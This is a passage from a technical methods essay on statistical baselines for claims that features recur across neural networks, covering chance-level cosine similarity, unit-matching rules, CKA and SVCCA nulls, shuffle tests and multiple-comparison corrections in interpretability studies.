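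Targeted search takes little work, and for some claims it is enough. Once Olsson and colleagues had a test for induction heads, they could apply it to one model after another, whereas cataloguing just five layers of InceptionV1 meant looking at more than a thousand neurons. Targeted search also makes sense for someone who needs one particular feature, say to monitor it in each new model, and doesn't care what share of the other features recur.

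Searching many networks for a given feature can support the claim that the feature exists in many networks. The denominator for this claim is the number of networks searched, so the researcher should report that number and how many of the searches failed. Olah and colleagues wrote that curve detectors appear in every "non-trivial" vision model they had carefully examined. That would be easier to judge with a count of the models and a definition of "non-trivial".

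A targeted search is more persuasive when the feature was unexpected and the researcher fixed its description before looking at the second network, because the prediction could then easily have failed. This is a strength of the high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues similarly argued that if neuroscientists found a previously unknown feature that artificial networks had predicted, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

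A targeted search gives only a lower limit on the share of features that recur. If the researcher in the example finds that 80 interpretable features recur and knows that the network has 1,000 features in all, she can say that at least 8% recur.

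## Work out how similar the best match would be by chance

After choosing networks and sampling units, a researcher looks for each unit's best match. Every unit has one, so its score means little until she knows how high the best match would score if the units were unrelated. In simple cases she can calculate this chance level before running anything. In harder cases she can at least work out what raises the score.

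### Random directions

Suppose a researcher compares the decoder vectors of two SAEs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Two random directions have a cosine of 0 on average, and the spread around 0 depends on the number of dimensions, d. In three dimensions every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely, as *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) notes, so a cosine of 0.9 is not unusual. As d grows, the cosines cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that in 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036 and more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero.

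The best of many candidates will lie well outside that range. For a given vector, the chance that one random candidate has a cosine above t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). Among N candidates, the expected number above t is therefore N·e^(−dt²/2). The best match lies near the value of t at which this number is one, and solving for t gives

t ≈ √(2 ln N / d).

The number of candidates matters much less than the number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, doubling the candidates from 32,768 to 65,536 raises t only from 0.202 to 0.208, while halving the dimensions would multiply t by 1.4.

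The formula is a rough guide and comes out too high, because e^(−dt²/2) overstates the probability more than tenfold at the sizes used here. For an accurate figure, the researcher can solve

½ · I(1 − t²; (d − 1)/2, ½) = 1/N,

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which any statistics package includes. In this table, each dictionary has N random vectors:

| Dimensions | N | Best match for one vector, rough formula | Best match for one vector, accurate | Best of all N × N pairs |
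|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 512 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The last column applies when you are shown the most similar pair from a whole comparison. That pair is the best of N² candidates, so 1/N² replaces 1/N in the equation. Two small dictionaries of unrelated vectors in 64 dimensions would produce a pair with a cosine of 0.58. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the corresponding law for the closest pair within a single set of random vectors.

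The same score can therefore be well above chance or close to it, depending on the dimension. *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, describes an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents as low consistency. A cosine of 0.35 would be about twice the chance level in 512 dimensions, but about what random vectors give in 64.

Some studies also count a pair that points in opposite directions as a match. This doubles the number of candidates but barely changes the chance level, which stays at about 0.18 in 512 dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does this only for principal components, the directions along which data vary most, because their sign is arbitrary. It keeps the sign for SAE latents. Its default threshold for a match is 0.7. Two random directions in 64 dimensions reach 0.7 less than once in ten billion tries, so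 almost any match at that threshold looks secure against this null, which is a reason to distrust the null.

### Why real activations raise the chance level

The calculation so far assumes that every direction is equally likely, but a few directions usually account for much of the variation in real activations. The activations also often have a large average shared by every input. Decoder vectors have to reconstruct these activations, so they tend to be concentrated in the same directions.

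Unrelated vectors can be similar just because they all have a component in the same direction. Suppose every decoder vector in both dictionaries has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction and is otherwise random. Any two of them then have an average cosine of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining three quarters of each vector's squared length is random, so in 512 dimensions the best of 32,768 candidates has a cosine of about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or 0.38, compared with 0.18 for fully random vectors.

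Vectors that occupy only part of the space have the same effect. If they fill 64 of the 512 dimensions evenly, the right value of d is 64, and the best of 32,768 candidates scores about 0.48. When the variation is uneven, a useful summary is the effective rank, which Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, uses to study Llama 3.2 3B:

R = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If 64 components have equal variance and the rest have none, R is 64. The squared cosine of two random vectors with this spread averages roughly 1/R, so R takes the place of d in the rough formula.

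Simulating the chance matches is more reliable. The researcher measures the mean and covariance of the second dictionary's decoder vectors, draws N random vectors with the same mean and covariance, and finds the best match among them for each vector in the first dictionary. She can make the null even harder to beat by using random mixtures of real decoder vectors, or the directions of the network's activations on randomly chosen tokens. These random vectors tend to point in the same general directions as the real ones but don't correspond to any particular latent.

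### Accidental matches between rare features

Correlation between activations has a chance level too. If two units fire with varying strength on every token, their correlation is also the cosine of the angle between two lists with one entry per token. With 30,000 tokens, the best of 32,768 unrelated candidates would have a correlation of only about 0.02. The calculation is quite different for SAE latents, because they fire rarely.

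Suppose two SAEs each have 5,000 latents that fire on exactly one token, chosen independently at random from 30,000. If a latent in the first SAE fires on the same token as one in the second, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each fires. The chance that none of the 5,000 candidates in the second SAE fires on a given token is (1 − 1/30,000)^5,000, or about 85%. So each of these latents in the first SAE has about a 15% chance of a perfect match, and about 770 of the 5,000 would have one by chance.

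Requiring at least two firings removes nearly all the perfect chance matches, but partial ones remain common. If all the rare latents fire on two tokens with equal strength, one shared token gives a correlation of about 0.5, and 49% of latents will have a partner that good. Unequal strengths can raise the correlation, which reaches 0.9 when both latents fire three times as strongly on the shared token as on their other one. If each latent instead fires on four tokens with equal strength, a correlation of 0.5 requires two shared tokens, and the chance of finding such a partner falls to about one in 2,500.

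The simplest remedy is to use more text. A latent that fires once in 30,000 tokens will fire about 33 times in a million, and with that many firings accidental overlap is negligible. If the researcher can't get more text, she should report the latents with only a few firings as a separate group, with their own chance level. Dropping them would change which latents her percentage covers.

### One-to-one and many-to-one matching

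The rule for pairing units also affects the chance level. The simplest rule, many-to-one matching, pairs each unit in network A with its best match in network B, even if that match is already paired with another unit. One-to-one matching allows each unit only one partner.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried both rules on four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They correlated the activations of units in the same layer over the ImageNet validation images. For most units, the two rules gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the unit. The researchers suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

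Even with many-to-one matching, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and each also learns some that the other lacks.

Recent SAE studies use several versions of these rules. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares language models before and after the removal of some weights, reports three of them side by side, with a main threshold of 0.7:

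- The one-way rate counts every latent in A whose best match in B reaches the threshold.
- Greedy one-to-one matching accepts the most similar pair, removes both latents, accepts the most similar pair among the rest, and so on.
- The mutual-nearest-neighbour rate counts a pair only if each latent is the other's best match.

Suppose A has three latents for base64, whose cosines with latent b₁ in B are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80. The second also has a cosine of 0.75 with another latent, b₂, and all other cosines are low. The one-way match rate is 3/3. Greedy matching pairs the first latent with b₁ and the second with b₂, for a rate of 2/3. Only the first latent and b₁ are mutual nearest neighbours, so the mutual rate is 1/3. The one-way rate is always at least as high as the greedy rate, which is always at least as high as the mutual rate, so readers need to know which rule each paper used before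 comparing their match rates.

A fourth rule, common in SAE work, is the optimal assignment, the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers usually compute it with the Hungarian algorithm. It may not include the most similar pair. If a₁ has cosines of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂, the optimal assignment pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.6 instead of 1.0. At a threshold of 0.85, it finds no match where the greedy rule finds one.

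In practice, the choice of matching rule can make little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the average cosine was only slightly higher under many-to-one matching than under the Hungarian algorithm, and that the extra came from latents whose best match already had a partner. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked several methods of training dictionaries by how consistent their results were across seeds, and the ranking was the same whether it matched latents by decoder cosine or by how strongly they fired on 50,000 images. But a ranking can stay the same even if every score changes, so anyone who reports the scores themselves needs a null computed with the same matching rule.

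### Matching groups of units

Networks may share information without sharing individual units, so *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) matches groups of neurons. It represents each neuron as a vector of its activations over many inputs. Two groups match if every neuron in each group is close to some weighted sum of the neurons in the other. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes any that the remaining neurons in the other layer can't reproduce closely enough. It stops when there are none left to remove. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain.

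Wang and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The similarity score was very low in most convolutional layers and close to zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, but even there almost no single neurons or small groups of neurons matched. They discounted the higher scores because accurate networks must agree near the output, and early layers receive the same images and have few dimensions, which makes similarity more likely.

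Chance matches are also more likely when there are few inputs. If a layer has as many independent neurons as there are inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can reproduce any list of activations, and every neuron in the other network has a perfect match. Chance can only raise this score, so it cannot explain Wang and colleagues' low scores. They left open whether the networks had learned different things or their measure was too strict.

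### The rotated-neuron baseline

Formulas for random vectors leave out the fact that both networks process the same text and learn from it. The best-known attempt to include this in the baseline is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. Then they scored each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy as follows:

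1. Find the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four copies.
2. In each of those copies, multiply the activations of every layer by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation. Every neuron is replaced by a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer.
3. Find the original neuron's highest correlation with any of these mixtures.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 1, and average over the four copies.

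Gurnee and colleagues called this difference the excess correlation and counted a neuron as universal if it exceeded 0.5, a threshold they say no principle dictates. Only 1,253 neurons did, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron that passed usually had a close match in all four other copies. The gap between its best and worst score across them averaged only 0.105, which is hard to attribute to chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later used the same baseline and threshold to follow five copies of GPT-2 small through training.

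The mixtures come from a trained network and the same text, there are as many candidates as before, and they contain nearly all the information in the original layer. They lack only the division of that information into individual neurons. The excess correlation therefore measures whether single neurons do the same jobs in different networks, not whether the networks contain the same information. The test can be severe, because a neuron with a best match of 0.9 fails if some mixture already correlates with it at 0.5.

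The baseline is probably too easy to beat for neurons that fire rarely. A random mixture of thousands of neurons is active on nearly every token, so it will correlate poorly with a neuron that is inactive on most of them. Most of the universal neurons in this study were of this kind, with low average activity and occasional large spikes, while the activity of the others roughly followed a bell curve. Some of the excess correlation over the baseline may therefore reflect how rarely a neuron fires. With 100 million tokens, accidental overlap like that in the example above is not a concern, but two rarely firing neurons can still match because both respond to one particular token, and the baseline does little to rule out such matches.

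### Comparing directions across networks

Two SAEs trained on the same network share a coordinate system, so the researcher can compare their decoder vectors directly. She can't do that with SAEs from separately trained networks. If all the activations at one layer of a network are rotated and the next layer's weights are changed to undo the rotation, the network gives the same output for every input, but each decoder vector points in a different direction. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, stresses that networks that compute the same function can differ in this way. If two networks differ by a random rotation, as some researchers argue, identical features will have cosines at the chance level. If the networks have different widths, like Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B with 3,584, the cosine between their vectors is undefined.

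One solution is to fit an alignment. The researcher collects n pairs of vectors that ought to correspond, such as the two networks' activations on the same tokens, and finds the rotation or other linear map that brings the first vector in each pair closest to the second. But the fitted map will also reflect coincidences in the data. If the vectors have 512 dimensions and there are 512 pairs, some linear map will almost always take the first vector in every pair exactly to the second, even if all the vectors are random.

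Chance similarity falls slowly as the number of pairs grows. A linear map fitted to n pairs of unrelated random vectors in d dimensions explains about d/n of the variation, which is half for 512 dimensions and 1,024 pairs. A rotation fits noise less well because it has fewer than half as many adjustable numbers as a general linear map. When n is much larger than d, the average cosine between unrelated vectors after the best rotation is about 0.85 × √(d/n). In 512 dimensions, this is 0.27 with 5,120 pairs and still 0.08 with 51,200.

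The cure is to score the alignment on pairs that played no part in fitting it:

1. Split the pairs into two sets. If they come from text, put whole documents in one set or the other, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations.
2. Fit the alignment on one set.
3. Apply it to the other set and measure similarity there.

If the networks are unrelated, the average cosine on the second set will be about zero, unless a few directions dominate the vectors. A rotation that lines up those directions can make almost any pair somewhat more similar, including new pairs, so the researcher still needs a null with realistic vectors.

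A rotation may also be too limited, because scaling some neurons' activations up and others down doesn't change the function a network computes if the next layer compensates. Armenta compared networks with copies rescaled in this way, and none of the eight standard similarity measures that returned a value showed them to be equivalent. A general linear map would undo the rescaling, but it would also fit more noise.

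When nobody knows which items correspond, a researcher can search for the alignment, often by running an optimiser from many starting points and keeping the best result. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) does this to compare vision networks with human judgements of which objects look alike. It reports the highest matching rate from 500 attempts, so it also calculates chance as the highest rate among 500 random matchings, and repeats that simulation 1,000 times. This raises the baseline, because a random one-to-one pairing gets one item right on average, however many items there are, but the best of 500 such pairings typically gets five right.

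Lan and colleagues compared two whole sets of vectors using measures that rotation doesn't affect, rather than fitting rotations to single vectors. These measures have their own chance level.

### Whole-space measures with too few inputs

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common of these measures. For each network, it tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs in a set. It then measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual version of the table also compares each input with itself. In a space with many dimensions, activations for unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. The tables then agree even if the networks have nothing in common.

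For random activations spread evenly over d dimensions, the chance level of CKA with n inputs is about

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated 768-dimensional networks would score about 0.43, and two 4,096-dimensional ones 0.80. The wider pair scores higher only because it is wider. With 100,000 inputs, the scores would drop to below 0.01 and about 0.04.

Dominant directions lower the chance level of CKA, although they raise it for cosines. They make the angles between inputs less close to right angles, so the diagonal matters less. The formula then uses the effective rank R, which is smaller than d, in place of d. The researcher can also use an unbiased version of CKA, which corrects for the diagonal.

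Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), one of the measures Lan and colleagues used, reduces each network's activations to their main directions, finds the weighted sums of those directions that correlate most highly between the networks, and averages the correlations. Finding those sums is a fitted alignment, so SVCCA has the same weakness. If it keeps k directions from each of two unrelated networks, the squared correlations average about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 100 directions and 1,000 inputs this is 0.1, so the correlations are around 0.3. Lan and colleagues compared decoder vectors, so in their case n was the number of latent pairs. They also scored randomly paired latents, and any such inflation would raise those scores too.

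Measures based on nearest neighbours are much less affected. For each input, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual k-NN) finds the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculates the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. With n inputs, this fraction averages k/(n − 1) by chance, whatever the width of the networks. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

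A low chance level makes it easy to get extremely small p-values. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) calculates that, with ten neighbours and 2,048 texts, the probability of two language models having an overlap of 0.4 or more by chance is on the order of 10 to the power of −143,449. But the calculation assumes that each network's neighbours are random, which is unrealistic for two models trained on text. The paper therefore puts less weight on the level of similarity than on the finding that it is higher between layers at similar depths.

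### Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence is that similarity scores between vision and language models rise as the language models become more capable. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and both can raise the scores by chance. Width raises them in the way described above. Depth raises them because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models produces 144 scores, and comparing two 48-layer models produces 2,304.

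Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both by calibrating each score against shuffled data. The method works for any similarity measure:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture's activations line up with those of an unrelated caption. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers.
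3. Repeat step 1 on the shuffled data, including the search for the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations), and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
5. If s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

With a threshold of 0.50, calibration turns a raw score of 0.60 into (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20, and leaves a perfect score at 1. In simulations with unrelated random data, the raw scores rose with width and depth, while the calibrated scores stayed at about zero. When each pair of layers was calibrated separately, selecting the highest score still inflated the result.

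They then repeated the original test with 1,024 captioned pictures, three families of language models and five of vision models. The 204 pairs of models had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input, a range in which the chance level of CKA can be very high. Before calibration, the CKA score rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45. For a measure based on the best-fitting rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual k-NN it stayed near 0.85.

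Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, their representations become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but find little evidence that the overall shape of the representations converges. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. A smaller test with video models gave the same pattern.

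The correction does not refute the original hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the test concerns whether similarity grows with scale, not whether it exists. The test also uses only 1,024 inputs, which makes even a calibrated score less able to detect a real but modest similarity between very wide models. Repeating it with a hundred times as many inputs would reduce the bias in the raw score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied the same calibration to every measure it compares, repeating the search over layers for each shuffle.

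The surviving result also does not establish that the models share features. Two networks can both place one photograph of a dog closest to another photograph of a dog without sharing any direction that represents dogs. To show that they share features, the researcher still has to match the units themselves and compare their scores with chance.

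## Put the null through the same selection and report the denominator

Gröger and colleagues repeated the search for the best pair of layers in every shuffle. The null has to go through every other selection step too, whether the researcher takes the best of many candidates, filters the pairs, or picks the layer or threshold that gives the clearest result. Otherwise she is comparing selected pairs with unselected ones.

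Suppose two dictionaries have nothing in common, and a researcher pairs each of 1,000 latents in one with its best match in the other. By chance, the latents in 50 of the pairs share one of the tokens on which they fire most strongly. She keeps those 50 pairs and discards the rest. All 50 now agree on a token, and if she shuffles the partners among them, hardly any will. Running the whole procedure on a null, including the pairing, would also keep about 50 pairs, so the seemingly decisive gap between 100% and nearly zero is not evidence that the dictionaries share features.

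### How 16,384 latents became a score of 0.70

The pipeline that Lan and colleagues built to compare language models contains several selection steps. For a given layer in each model, it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models. Pair each latent in the smaller model's SAE with the latent in the other SAE whose activations correlate with it most highly.
2. Drop pairs with a latent whose top five tokens include punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
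3. Keep only pairs that have at least one of their top five tokens in common.
4. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and drop latents that share a partner, so that the remaining pairs are one-to-one.
5. Score the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs with SVCCA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the distance between every two latents in each model and measures how well the two lists agree in rank order.
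6. Shuffle the partners, score the pairs again, and repeat to get a null.

The 0.70 for the two Gemma-2 models is the SVCCA score between layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model. Shuffled pairs scored 0.009. The RSA score was 0.195, against about 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Lan and colleagues interpret the lower RSA scores as a sign that the distances between latents agree less well than the overall subspaces do.

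The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs, with a range of roughly 10% to 30%. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 latents each, so a score of 0.70 covers perhaps 3,300 pairs and excludes the other 13,000 or so. Multiplying 0.70 by 20% would not give a valid overall score, because SVCCA is a property of a whole set of pairs and not an average over them. Lan and colleagues hypothesize only that the models share large subspaces of features, and they stress that many other parts of the dictionaries do not match.

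### Filters that remove failures

Some of the filters have a large effect. On a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the team compared two SAEs that differed only in their seed. The SVCCA score was 0.73 before filtering and 0.94 after they dropped latents that fire on full stops and padding. Shuffled pairs scored 0.004.

They had reasons for the filter besides the higher score. By the later layers, a model's activation at a punctuation mark may carry information about the words before it. One latent might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, and another on the mark in "that cat ate!" because of the food. Matching by activation could then pair a latent for names with a latent for food. They also suggested that a larger sample of text might separate the two, in which case the filter would be compensating for too little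 data. They suspected that latents sharing a partner add noise, because many directions collapse onto one. In one pair of Pythia layers, removing these latents raised the SVCCA score from 0.03 to 0.35.

They also checked that the gain on TinyStories did not come from simply removing latents. They picked seven other tokens at random, dropped the latents that fire on them, and repeated this ten times. The score stayed at 0.73. This shows that punctuation and padding latents differ from the rest, but filtering on seven random tokens may remove very few latents. A closer control would remove as many pairs as the real filter did.

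This pipeline has two kinds of filter. The first can be applied by looking at one network alone, as when a researcher drops latents that fire on punctuation. This is legitimate if she limits her claim to latents that fire on words. The second kind tests whether latents in the two networks match, and includes the shared-top-token filter, the correlation cut-off and the one-to-one rule. These are reasonable criteria for success, but latents that fail them should stay in the denominator. If a latent's best match fires on different words, for example, removing it removes evidence against universality.

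It also matters whether researchers make these choices before or after seeing the scores. Lan and colleagues filtered out punctuation pairs after noticing that they lowered the scores, and put the one-to-one results in the main text because those scores were mostly a little higher. They disclosed both decisions and published the many-to-one scores too. A researcher could avoid doubt by settling the filters on one pair of models and then applying them unchanged to pairs she has not yet examined.

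### What the shuffled-pair null rules out

Shuffling the partners keeps both sets of decoder vectors and changes only how they are paired. SVCCA's fitted alignment and vectors concentrated in a few directions would raise the shuffled scores too, so neither can account for a score far above this null.

The test is also not circular, even though Lan and colleagues chose the pairs by how they fire and then scored them by their decoder vectors. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that, even in SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly, two latents can fire identically and have decoder vectors at right angles, or have the same decoder vector and never fire together. So it is informative that latents which fire on the same tokens have similarly arranged decoder vectors in both models.

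Every pair in the shuffle has already passed a test of agreement, so the null does not show how many latents match or how much of the score the filters produced. It also does not show that the matching was precise. If both models place words with related meanings near each other, any rule that pairs a latent for "king" with some latent for "king" will beat a random pairing, even if the two latents respond to different uses of the word.

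Three other nulls would fill these gaps:

- **Mismatched text.** The researcher lines up one model's activations with the other model's activations on different documents, then repeats every step from the pairing onwards. The number of pairs that survive estimates how many would get through by chance.
- **Random partners that pass the filters.** She replaces each latent's partner with a random latent that shares one of its top tokens. If the score barely falls, the shared words explain it, and the activation correlation added little.
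- **Equally correlated pairs.** Lan and colleagues also scored groups of latents tied to a concept, such as emotions or time, and compared them with shuffled pairs and with random groups of the same size. They suggest that future work compare each group with an equally large set of correlated pairs from the whole dictionary. This would test whether latents about emotions match better than well-matched latents in general.

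The mismatched-text null may leave very few pairs, and SVCCA gives higher scores to small sets. For one pair of Pythia layers, shuffled pairs averaged 0.05 for the 228 latents about time and 0.15 for the 24 about emotions. The number of surviving pairs is therefore more useful than their score.

Shuffling incorrectly can also make a null too easy. For activations, she should move whole documents, as she does when splitting pairs to test an alignment. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees assume the samples are interchangeable and that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the groups. For RSA, she should shuffle the latents, so that all of a latent's distances move together. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which compares neurons in monkeys with descriptions in words, avoids shuffling individual entries in the table because that would destroy its structure and give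 "an implausibly easy null".

### Searching over layers, and multiple comparisons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many spots without allowing for how many would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats this mistake with BERT, a language model, using randomised weights. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews and correlated each principal component in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, although they did not expect these to survive a correction for the number of tests.

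Universality studies often run many tests too. Lan and colleagues compared 5 layers of Pythia-70m with 11 layers of Pythia-160m, leaving out the first layer of each model, for a total of 55 pairs. If none of the layers were related, about three pairs would pass at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95^55, or 94%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. Reaching it takes a lot of shuffles. The usual formula for the p-value is

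p = (1 + b) / (1 + K),

where K is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the real data. The 1s count the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/1001, as *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and language models, points out. The 55 Pythia tests would need at least 1,099 shuffles each, but Lan and colleagues used 100, for which the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. For the two Gemma-2 models they used 10, because the runs took longer, and ten shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. With 0.70 against 0.009, nobody needs a p-value to see that the pairing matters. For scores nearer to the null, the number of shuffles could decide the result.

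Calibrating against the highest score in each shuffle, as in the re-test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is more efficient because one threshold covers all 55 pairs and as few as 19 shuffles can give a p-value of 0.05. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers in the null. Gröger and colleagues show that inflation of the maximum grows at most in proportion to √(ln M) for M comparisons. Going from 144 layer pairs to 2,304 raises that factor by only a quarter. The search over layers therefore matters most when the individual scores are noisy or already inflated, as their CKA scores were.

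Searching over layers matters less for SVCCA scores on the Gemma models. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the same kind of pipeline to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and reported a peak of 0.73, at layers 14 and 19. Random pairs averaged between 0.005 and 0.034 in every comparison, so the search cannot explain the peak. The selection of pairs remains the larger concern. They also found that latents about emotion and time, taken together, scored 0.62, while latents about countries and people scored 0.03, and suggested that the models do not group countries with people. But the first score comes from layer 10 in both models and the second from layers 10 and 19, so the difference may be due to the layers.

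When a study tests many pairs of models, requiring no false positives at all can be too strict. Gröger and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and accepts every result up to and including that one. The procedure also needs enough shuffles. With 204 tests and 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so the procedure would accept either no results or at least 21.

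A researcher can also avoid the problem. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025), which compares audio models with brain scans, describes choosing the best layer on some of the sounds and scoring it on the others, so the search cannot inflate the score. *Excess Separability* (2026), a test of whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, reduces its result to a single number defined in advance, so it needs no correction across layers.

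Similarity that exceeds this kind of null can still leave open what the networks have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applied the layer-maximum null to a measure that Gröger and colleagues had not used. The measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that two models share. It depends on how the whole set of inputs is arranged, not only on each input's nearest neighbours, and it too rose with the models' capability after calibration. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree. Larger models may therefore agree on more than local neighbourhoods, though less on exact distances.

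### The strictest of several nulls

Every null preserves some properties of the data and destroys others, so a finding can beat one null and fail against another. A cautious researcher can run several nulls and require the finding to beat them all.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, did this on a large scale. He studied scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained separately on the activity of genes in single cells, which represent each gene as a vector. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how these vectors are arranged, such as whether genes that regulate one another lie close together. The study used four main kinds of null:

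- shuffling the coordinates of the vectors across genes;
- shuffling the labels for which pairs of genes regulate each other;
- rewiring the links between neighbouring genes while keeping each gene's number of links;
- shuffling the labels only among pairs of genes that are active together to a similar degree and have similar numbers of links.

The choice of null could change whether a result was significant. The gene vectors in scGPT form loops, and even in lung tissue, where the result was weakest, they had significantly more of this structure than vectors with shuffled coordinates in 11 of 12 layers. When the comparison was with the rewired links, none of 24 tests was significant. One hypothesis improved the prediction of regulatory pairs by 0.112 on the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was among the largest effects in the study, but it exceeded the null in only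 one of six combinations of tissue and data split.

The strictest test, which Kendiukhov calls the max-null audit, takes the 95th percentile of each null and subtracts the highest from the observed effect to get a strict margin. If the 95th percentiles are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, an effect of 0.05 beats two of the nulls but has a strict margin of −0.01. The average strict margin in the study was −0.005. It was +0.012 for immune tissue, −0.008 for one set of lung data, and −0.023 for a second set that Kendiukhov had kept out of all tuning. About 27 hypotheses had passed the null first used for them, but fewer than 15 passed the strict audit.

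Because he reported the failures, readers can judge the 15 survivors. If all 141 hypotheses were false, up to seven would pass a single test at the 5% level, so a few of the survivors could be luck. Many had to hold in several tissues and data splits, though, which makes luck less likely. The AI system also saw earlier results before it proposed new hypotheses, so the tests were not independent, and no standard correction fits them exactly. Thirty of the 141 hypotheses were variations in method rather than separate claims about the models. The success rate is 10.6% if the denominator includes them, and 15 survivors would be 13.5% of the other 111.

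The strictest null can also be too strict, because a true claim will fail against a null that preserves the structure the claim is about. When Kendiukhov added more biological information to his best predictor, its raw effect grew from 0.094 to 0.134, but it stopped beating the nulls. He attributes this to overlap between the added information and what the nulls preserve. He also suggests that the lung results may be weaker because the databases of known gene relationships are less complete for lung tissue. A report should therefore state each null, what it preserves and the margin against it, along with the final verdict.

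### Writing the result with its denominator

Lan and colleagues published the number of latent pairs left after filtering for two pairs of models. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the dictionary has 32,768 latents. The token filter left 8,170 pairs and the one-to-one rule left 4,796, or 14.6% of the dictionary. The final share averaged 13% across all 55 Pythia layer pairs and was below 10% in 18 of them. For Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the average was 18%. Without the full counts, readers could not tell that the "typically 20%" in the text is a fair summary for Gemma but too high for Pythia.

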